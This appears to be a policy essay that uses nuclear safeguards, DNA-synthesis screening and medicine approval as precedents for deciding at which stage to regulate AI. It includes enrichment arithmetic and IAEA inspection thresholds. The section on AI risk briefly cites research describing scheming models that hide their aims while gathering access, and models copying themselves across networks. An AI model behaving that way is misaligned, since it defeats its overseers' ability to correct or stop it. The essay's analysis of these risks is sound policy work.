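# Which Stage to Control: Nuclear Material, Biological Research and Medicines as Precedents for AI Oversight

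## What it means to control a technology at one stage of its life

Governments regulate dangerous technologies at very different stages between the first research and the final use. In nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, inspectors concentrate on the material that a bomb needs. In biosecurity, which aims to keep dangerous organisms from escaping or becoming weapons, officials concentrate on laboratories and, more recently, on the companies that make DNA. Drug regulators concentrate on the period before a medicine goes on sale, and continue to monitor it afterwards. Lawmakers must now choose which stage to regulate for artificial intelligence (AI), and writers on AI policy often look to these three older regimes for guidance.

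*New Video*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), shows an inspector at a gas centrifuge plant in the Netherlands collecting samples, checking inventories and verifying enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in the uranium. The centrifuges raise that share from 0.71% to the 6% or less that industry uses, but the same technology could raise it above 85%, which is weapons grade. The IAEA therefore inspects uranium at the enrichment stage, before any bomb exists.

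Suppliers of synthetic DNA do their checking when a customer places an order. The White House issued a policy on this screening in November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, summarises its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science money may buy only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Suppliers must screen for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories.

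A company with a new pill has to satisfy a regulator before selling it, but the regulator's oversight starts earlier. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing.

A *lifecycle stage* is one step in a technology's path from research, through inputs, production and release, to use. The *control stage* is the lifecycle stage at which a regime places its main permissions, inspections or bans, though it may have lesser controls at other stages. A *chokepoint* is a stage that every route to the harm must pass through and that few actors control.

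Not every control stage is a chokepoint. Fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb, comes close because no one can build a nuclear weapon without it and few states can make it. Enrichment alone is not a chokepoint, because a bomb-maker can use plutonium instead. In biology, Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, call synthetic DNA and RNA an "outstanding biotech governance chokepoint" in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. On the strict definition, the term is a little generous, because their own goal for 2030, that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers, would still leave some that do not.

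### The life of an AI model

Bombs, germs and pills are familiar objects. The stages of an AI model need more explaining.

Developers train an AI model on enormous quantities of text, images and audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that a single company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider instead of owning a data centre. The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of calculations that go into it.

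Pre-training gives an AI model a broad base of information. Developers then refine that base in post-training, using examples of particular tasks and rewards for good answers. This takes less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Training produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and running one copy takes only a small fraction of the computing used to train it. Developers can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. This technique, called distillation, lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights.

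A developer's staff may use a model before the public sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The internal version may differ a good deal from the public one. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and systems that can write experimental code or launch training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internal systems among the worst gaps in what the public and policymakers can see.

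Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights and offer access through a website or a programming interface, or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Most people use a model as part of a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Use continues for as long as anyone runs the model or system, and developers keep updating it during that time.

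Developers use today's AI model to help build the next one, so the stages from chips to use do not form a straight line. Internal deployment feeds back into training, and Kwon and Casper therefore place it upstream of public release. Uranium enrichment has no similar feedback, because the uranium does not help design better centrifuges. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed a control on this feedback. As the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants US law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a highly capable model may help improve future models. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days.

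### Four lifecycles side by side

Bold type marks the control stage of each regime. Biosecurity has two.

| Stage | Nuclear weapon | Engineered pathogen | Medicine | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Weapon physics and design | **Laboratory work on dangerous organisms: permits and containment rules** | Search for a compound, animal tests | Algorithms and model design |
| Inputs | **Fissile material: accounting and inspection** | **Synthetic DNA: screening of orders** | Active ingredients | Chips, data, skilled staff |
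| Production | Building the warhead | Assembling and growing the organism | Manufacture | Training, which yields the weights |
| Trial or in-house use | Test explosions | Experiments on cells and animals | Trials in people | Internal deployment |
| Release | Handover to armed forces | Accidental escape or deliberate attack | **Sale: approval beforehand** | **Public release: most legal duties so far** |
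| Use | Detonation | Spread from person to person | Prescription, with surveillance for side effects | Use by customers and the public |

The AI column is the least settled. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules, some in force and some only proposed, and found that duties apply mainly when a developer releases a system to outsiders. California's and New York's laws do mention internal use, but they leave trigger words such as "extensively" undefined. The European Union's AI Act also appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. Tam explains in *United States* that the US administration has favoured voluntary safeguards and that no federal bill for mandatory ones had become law by late November 2026. Several people pressing for change want control to start at an earlier stage. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation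 We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases, and Amodei's proposal would extend risk assessment to internal training and use.

The regimes also have different aims. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), the British medicines regulator exists to ensure that products are safe and effective, and it helps to secure their supply. IAEA inspectors work to prevent one particular product, the nuclear weapon, from ever being made. A check just before sale suits medicines, because the public wants them and the open question is whether they work safely. It would be useless to the inspectors, because a state that builds a bomb does not bring it to market. AI resembles both cases, since millions of people want it and it might do enormous damage. The institute's view that there is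 "no perfect analogue for AI" seems right.

### Five tests of a control stage

Some stages are better places for control than others, and five questions help to tell them apart.

1. Can anyone reach the harm without passing this stage? The owner of a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA inside the user's own laboratory, has no need to send an order to a supplier.
2. Can a regulator see the activity? An AI supercomputer can draw dozens of megawatts and fill a building the size of several football fields, while a new algorithm fits on a laptop.
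3. How few actors hold it? One company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which the leading chip factories depend.
4. Can an inspector tell harmful use from benign? Uranium at 5% is reactor fuel and at 90% it is bomb material, and a sample shows which.
5. Does intervention come before the harm is irreversible? A drug company can recall a bad pill from pharmacies, but no one can recall weights from every computer that has downloaded them.

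Part of this list comes from Sastry and colleagues, who asked why computing power looks easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. They named four properties: detectability, excludability (whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it), quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rated compute high on all four. They rated data and algorithms no higher than medium on any property, and a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration.

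The question about visibility covers what Sastry and colleagues call detectability and quantifiability, and the question about how few actors hold a stage matches their supply chain concentration. Their excludability falls under the question of bypass, since actors can get past a gatekeeper who cannot turn them away. The list adds bypass itself, the difference between harmful and benign use, and irreversibility. Sastry and colleagues raise all three, but as limits on governing compute. They warn of narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute, they observe that a regulator who has found a data centre must still separate its AI work from everything else it runs, and they would reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting in advance. A comparison across technologies has to put these three questions on the same footing as the others, because visibility, which matters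 so much for a hidden enrichment plant, is hardly a problem for a pill whose maker brings it to the regulator.

The tests often conflict. At early stages there is plenty of time to act but little evidence of purpose. An order for chips looks the same whether the buyer means to train a maths tutor or a tool for breaking into computers. The purpose is plainer at the stage of use, but by then there may be millions of users and the damage may have begun. Sastry and colleagues note that regulation in most sectors focuses on harmful products and their use. They argue that this would not be enough against the most severe risks from AI, because copies of a model are hard to find, thieves may take the weights of a model that its developer never published, and a single small deployment could produce a pathogen design or computer virus that then spreads widely. Their case is strongest for harms that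 spread this way. A rule at the point of use would be enough for a model that gives one customer bad tax advice. They also list drawbacks of early control, including threats to privacy and the concentration of power.

How well a control does on one test can also depend on another. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls the companies that make DNA from a customer's text file "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". The timing of that checkpoint is excellent, but only while customers have to go through those companies. That is why the new US policy also requires benchtop DNA synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised.

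No regime's designers worked through such a list first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American DNA screening as a progression of reactive steps that government and private companies took after scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002.

### Three kinds of AI risk

A regulator also has to know which harm the control is meant to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. For choosing which stage to control, it is more useful to sort harms by whether an outsider, the model itself or its owner causes them. This sorting leaves out a good deal. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to discrimination and system failures that already affect people, and observes that many risks come from a specific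 system in a specific setting rather than from what the underlying model can do.

Misuse by outsiders means that a customer, a thief or anyone else with access uses a model to hurt people. The standard examples are a cyberattack and a biological weapon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether a model is suited to either use depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He runs a company that sells such models, so he has an interest in the view that a careful developer can manage the danger, but the claim that safeguards matter is hard to dispute.

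Loss of control means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop the model. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming" systems, which hide their aims while they gather access and resources. Sastry and colleagues mention a model that copies itself through networks like a computer worm. Careless training, or a developer who cannot see what the model is doing, would be enough to cause loss of control, even if nobody had bad intentions.

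Abuse of power by a model's owners is the least discussed of the three risks, perhaps because the danger comes from the people expected to guard against the other two. The model does what its owner wants, which is something the public would refuse if it knew. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research until it holds economic and political power that no one outside has noticed, and democratic institutions give way slowly or all at once. Kwon and Casper give a more ordinary example, in which a company applies its best system to detailed records of its users' behaviour, including their emotional responses, to keep them engaged. The owner could also be a state, and Sastry and colleagues count surveillance to oppress whole populations among the extreme risks of AI.

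## Why nuclear control settled on fissile material

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs a design, fissile material and workshops. Governments still guard their weapon designs closely, but international control centers on the material because others can work out a design independently. In the 1960s an American laboratory tested how long that might take.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which develops nuclear weapons in California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone. American analysts then called the next state to acquire the bomb the "Nth country", and the two physicists played the part of its scientists. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they had to put every question to their supervisors in writing so that not even a facial expression could give them a hint.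 A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the next year.

They finished a design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, but nobody built it. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, reports that James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer, told the team it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its likely yield was of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

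Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore's recruits came from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Government reviewers have also removed the main conclusions from the public version of the report. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the designers' confidence, though the redactions hide most of their reasons. The experiment is good evidence that keeping designs secret will not hold back a state with able scientists, but much weaker evidence about a small group without them.

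Material was a far bigger obstacle. In the report's estimate, plutonium was the imaginary programme's largest expense. A reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in the money of the day, and running them would take several hundred staff and about $10 million a year. The imaginary treasury ruled that the country could afford only one kind of fissile material.

### A plan to own the dangerous plants

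American officials had come to a similar view twenty years earlier, when no other country had the bomb. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, took charge of a committee on the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, under the chairmanship of David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

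The Acheson-Lilienthal Report accepted that the basic science was already known around the world and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Uranium was easier to control because it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium, the nearest alternative, is useful only to someone who already has a good deal of uranium. The report argued that protecting the world against the misuse of atomic energy would be far harder if it could come from clay or iron.

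The consultants then unanimously rejected the obvious arrangement, in which every country runs its own nuclear industry, promises not to make bombs and admits inspectors. Most of the work that leads to a reactor also leads to a bomb, so an inspector in a lawful plant has to guess what its owners intend. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students worked. The consultants doubted that talented people would take such a dreary job, and expected inspectors who did no research of their own to fall behind the engineers they were watching. Suspicion was the deepest problem, because a country that doubted its neighbour's word would have a strong reason to start a secret programme.

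Their alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every "dangerous" activity, including uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep the rest, such as radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and some kinds of power station. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because anyone other than the authority who opened a uranium mine or an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to prove a motive.

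A government might still seize the plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not expect guards to stop it. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposes spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that no seizure would put the others at a disadvantage. The consultants estimated that a state that seized its plants would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and that everyone else would know what it was doing.

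The weak point was the list of safe activities, which depended on "denaturing", a way of spoiling fissile material for bombs while leaving it fit for reactors. A 1972 study for the U.S. Congress found that nobody had yet demonstrated this in practice. That finding is a little too negative about uranium. Uranium-235 is useless for a bomb when diluted with enough uranium-238, the heavier and far more common form, as it is in ordinary reactor fuel. But anyone with an enrichment plant can undo the dilution. Plutonium is even harder to spoil, because chemists can separate it from any other element.

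### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority. Mining executives had lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and the plan asked for "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities, which allowed the authority to control them without owning them. Violators would face swift penalties, and none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

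Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban nuclear weapons before discussing how to check compliance. Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, whereas the American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs.

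A compromise on timing probably would not have helped. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months of debate in which neither government changed its position. On 30 December 1946, the UN commission nevertheless adopted a report based largely on the American proposals (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949. The General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

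American officials disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it would need 20 years. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant said three or four, and they were right. Analysts writing for Congress inferred that low estimates of Soviet ability influenced the American position. That is plausible, since a government that expects a long monopoly has little reason to hurry.

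When the talks collapsed, governments gave up the principle that no single country should own a plant able to make bomb material, and no worldwide treaty has restored it.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

President Eisenhower took a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, suggesting that the nuclear powers hand over some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would share it out for peaceful uses. The agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957 but never became the large bank of material he had described. It helps its members use nuclear technology and applies safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The historian Röhrlich adds in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to turn public attention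 away from its military side.

So the world adopted something close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had thought hopeless, in which countries own the plants and outsiders inspect them. At first the inspections covered only some plants, and the new policy spread the technology faster than it spread the inspections. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in exchange for India's promise to use them peacefully.

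The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended inspection to nearly every country. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire a nuclear weapon and to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

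The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention enrichment. Many governments read Article IV as a right to enrich. American officials have often denied that any such specific right exists, but the treaty does not ban enrichment. A member state may therefore build an enrichment plant, train people to run it and store what it produces, as long as it declares the material and does not make a bomb. It may later leave the treaty on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

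In 1946, enrichment was on the list of activities considered too dangerous for any country to run for itself. Two decades later, the treaty's drafters let every country run it under inspection in exchange for signatures. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and ambitions for more, and it is hard to imagine either joining a treaty that closed enrichment to them while leaving it open to the five nuclear powers. In Röhrlich's view, governments chose the instruments that enough of them would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

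### How much of the path is shared

The treaty forbids making a weapon but leaves most of the earlier steps lawful. Whether other countries get enough warning depends on how much work remains when a state with a lawful stock of uranium decides to build a bomb. Engineers measure that work in separative work units (SWU).

An enrichment plant splits its uranium, called feed, into a richer product and a leftover stream, called tails. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the standard definition. The SWU expresses the effort that a particular split takes, and it is not a unit of energy. Each stream has a value that depends on x, its fraction of uranium-235:

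V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work W is the value of the product and the tails minus the value of the feed, each multiplied by its mass. P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed:

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Physicists chose this form so that, under ideal conditions, a centrifuge does the same amount of separative work in a year whatever the concentration of the gas inside it. One figure can therefore describe a plant's capacity for making either reactor fuel or bomb material. An MIT course note treats the cost of an enrichment job as proportional to its separative work.

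The standard example starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves tails of 0.3%. Because the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, making 1 kg of uranium at 90% takes (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of natural uranium and leaves 217 kg of tails. With V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, this requires about 193 SWU.

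The table shows how much of that total the operator has already spent at each level on the way.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium still in process, for 1 kg at 90% | Work done so far | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4% (typical reactor fuel) | 24 kg | 128 SWU | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

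Most of the enrichment work comes early because the plant has the most material to process then. By the time the uranium reaches 4%, the plant has already discarded 194 of the 217 kg it needs to remove.

The scale of civil industry makes this more worrying. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Enriching that fuel to 4% takes about 5.3 SWU per kilogram, or some 105,000 SWU in all. The same capacity applied to natural uranium could in principle yield more than 500 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, and starting from 4% fuel would take only about a third as much work per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. These figures understate the difficulty, because a bomb-maker would have to rearrange the centrifuges and then turn the uranium into a weapon. Even so, a state with a civil enrichment industry can come most of the way to bomb material without breaking any treaty.

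Sampling uranium cannot show an inspector what its owner will do with it later. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched, because a bomb made from much less enriched uranium would be impractically large. But the work of enrichment rises steadily through that threshold, and a state with a stock just under 20% has already done nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade. Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises have been about where peaceful use ends and dangerous use begins, and that governments settle this by negotiation. Physics still narrows the dispute, because a government that enriches uranium far beyond reactor fuel is pressed to explain why, as Iran was when it began enriching to 60% in 2021 and called the purpose peaceful. Between reactor fuel and weapons grade, however, governments have to agree on where to set the limit.

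### Controls on who may buy an enrichment plant

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", extending the argument about peaceful use to the explosion itself.

The exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. The suppliers agreed to sell listed nuclear equipment only under safeguards. The early guidelines called for little more than restraint in sales related to enrichment and to reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

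In 2011 the group replaced that general advice with specific conditions. A country that wants to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology must be a member in good standing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have safeguards on all its nuclear material. It must also accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, or belong to an approved regional inspection system, a concession that suited Argentina and Brazil. Sellers should supply enrichment machines as a "black box", which the buyer can run without learning how to copy. The buyer must also promise not to enrich above 20%.

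These conditions make it harder for countries to use a right the treaty gives them. Under Article IV any member may still enrich uranium, but a government that cannot buy a plant has to develop its own, which takes years and a lot of money. Critics in developing countries say that sellers are narrowing a right the treaty gave to all members. Their complaint has some merit, although the treaty does not oblige any country to sell its most sensitive machinery to whoever asks.

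Supplier controls have two weaknesses. The guidelines are not law, and members can make exceptions, as they did in 2008 when they opened civil nuclear trade with India although it was outside the treaty. The controls also do little once the know-how has spread. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a subcontractor to the enrichment company Urenco. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuge designs, like bomb designs, are information, and export controls only delay their spread.

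Much of the present dispute concerns friends of the United States. In a 2009 nuclear cooperation deal with the United States, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and many American nonproliferation specialists want every new partner to accept the same terms. The Saudi energy minister said in January 2025 that his country would enrich uranium and sell it. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, the United States backed a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

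Opponents of new enrichment plants argue, from figures like those in the table, that each plant brings another government close to having weapons-grade uranium, and that its neighbours will notice. Supporters reply that Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all have enrichment plants and have not built bombs, and that a country dependent on imported fuel is exposed if its supplier cuts it off. For a country with a few reactors, buying fuel is cheaper than enriching it. The risk of a cut-off is a fairer argument for building a plant, and the IAEA has tried to address it with a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, a small version of the bank that Eisenhower proposed. The reserve has held 90 tonnes since 2019, about enough to fill the core of one large reactor. That would help a country through a temporary cut-off, but it will hardly satisfy a government that wants a plant so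 that it has the option of building a bomb.

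## How nuclear material is accounted for, and where inspection fails

Once governments had let countries own their nuclear plants, they needed a way to detect missing material. Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and sends them to the IAEA in Vienna, whose inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material itself.

### How much matters, and how soon

Every plant loses a little material in its pipes and filters, so inspectors need to know how large a loss should worry them. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. These figures allow for waste in manufacture, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Critics have long argued, probably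 correctly, that an experienced designer could build a bomb with much less, though the IAEA based its figures on a state's first weapon.

The timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should notice a loss. They roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates this time at seven to ten days for metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three months to a year for uranium below 20%.

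| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium inside spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

For the most dangerous material, the inspection goal allows more time between visits than a state is estimated to need to make bomb parts. A state that already holds plutonium metal could finish the parts ten days after an inspector's visit, almost three weeks before the next one.

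### One inspection cycle

Under the safeguards agreement that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires, a state first gives the IAEA the design of each plant, and the two sides divide the plant into areas whose contents inspectors can balance like a bank account. The operator records everything that enters or leaves an area, and the state reports these movements to the IAEA after the end of each month. States once had until 180 days before a new plant received nuclear material to submit its design. In the early 1990s the IAEA began asking for the design as soon as a government decides to build. Iran stopped following this newer rule in 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), it is the only state with such an agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not follow the rule.

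Inspectors then check the declaration at a few key points, such as the place where uranium cylinders enter the plant and the store where finished fuel waits. They count items, weigh some of them, hold radiation detectors against others and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratory outside Vienna. They rarely measure everything. Suppose a store has N similar containers, and a thief would have to empty d of them to collect one significant quantity. Inspectors who accept a chance β of missing the theft need to test about n containers, chosen at random:

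n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If a store holds 200 cans with 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in each, a thief who needs 25 kg can get it by emptying ten cans. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty cans, inspectors have to test about 41. A thief who takes a little from every can is harder to catch, because each can is then only slightly short, so inspectors also measure a few cans very precisely.

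Between visits the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors put seals on containers, doors and valves, and cameras photograph places such as the ponds where spent fuel cools. A seal breaks or changes when someone opens a container, but it cannot stop them. As long as the seals are intact and the camera record has no gaps, inspectors can trust their last measurement without repeating it. They call this "continuity of knowledge". If they lose it, they have to measure the material again.

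Usually once a year, the operator stops work and measures everything in the area. Inspectors check the result and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A fuel plant that starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should hold 520 kg. If the operator finds only 517 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Someone may have stolen it, but dust in a filter or a scale that reads slightly low would have the same effect, and in some years the MUF is negative.

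Power reactors are much easier to check because their fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Inspectors verified the stock at Iran's Bushehr power station in September and October 2026, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report on Iran. The inspectors also prepared to check the station's spent fuel before the operator moves it to dry storage, probably in 2027.

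### When the measurement error is larger than a bomb

Accounting works worst in plants that handle material in bulk, as liquid, powder or gas. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. The IAEA expects a well-run reprocessing plant to measure its plutonium to within about 1%. At full capacity, Rokkasho's annual balance would therefore be uncertain by about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

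The problem gets worse once inspectors have to decide when to raise an alarm. If one standard deviation is 80 kg and they want an honest operator to face only one false alarm in 20 years, they can act only when the MUF exceeds about 130 kg. A thief would then have to take about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of using the accounts to detect the theft.

Closing the balance every month cuts the plutonium each balance covers to about 670 kg and the error to just under 7 kg, so the accounts would very probably reveal a sudden theft of 22 kg. A thief could still take 700 g a month and have a significant quantity within a year. Adding up the monthly balances catches some of this slow theft. Random errors partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg over the year, but if the same instrument reads 1% low every month, the errors add up to 80 kg again.

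The IAEA therefore adds evidence that does not depend on weighing. For Rokkasho, it arranged for inspectors to be present while the plant runs, instruments to track the liquid in the tanks, and a shared on-site laboratory to analyse samples quickly. Inspectors also examined the pipework during construction, before concrete covered it. Whitlock (2024) cites Rokkasho as an example of how builders can make a plant easier to inspect, but points out that designing for inspection is voluntary.

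A British accident shows how much material a modern plant can lose track of. In April 2005 operators at Sellafield, in north-west England, found that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for about eight months. The leaked liquid contained around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. It was not stolen and stayed inside a sealed concrete cell. A discrepancy in the accounts helped prompt the search, but far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

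### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s, and inspectors visited its declared uranium at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found nothing missing. Meanwhile Iraq was building centrifuges and enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method from the 1940s that most specialists considered obsolete. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi government started a crash plan to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

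The accounts had been correct, but they left out the secret plants. The IAEA had a legal right to request a "special inspection" anywhere in a country, but it had never done so at an undeclared site, and in Iraq it would hardly have known where to look.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to also declare their uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of listed equipment and any fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two, and wipe surfaces with cloths. A laboratory can then find uranium particles too small to see and measure their enrichment, often years after the room was cleaned.

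The protocol is voluntary, which limits what the IAEA can conclude. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in the early 2020s the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries, and was still looking for undeclared activity in another 60. For 45 countries without a protocol in force, it could vouch only for declared material. Its conclusions are narrower still for countries with nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the conclusions covered only particular items and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty.

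### A. Q. Khan and the suppliers outside the club

A. Q. Khan's network got around export controls by organising its own supply. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, companies in Dubai handled the shipping, and small engineering firms in Europe sold it parts and machine tools. Some of those firms were in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but a single item seldom looked suspicious. Pakistan was outside both the group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no inspector visited the laboratory where Khan's team enriched uranium.

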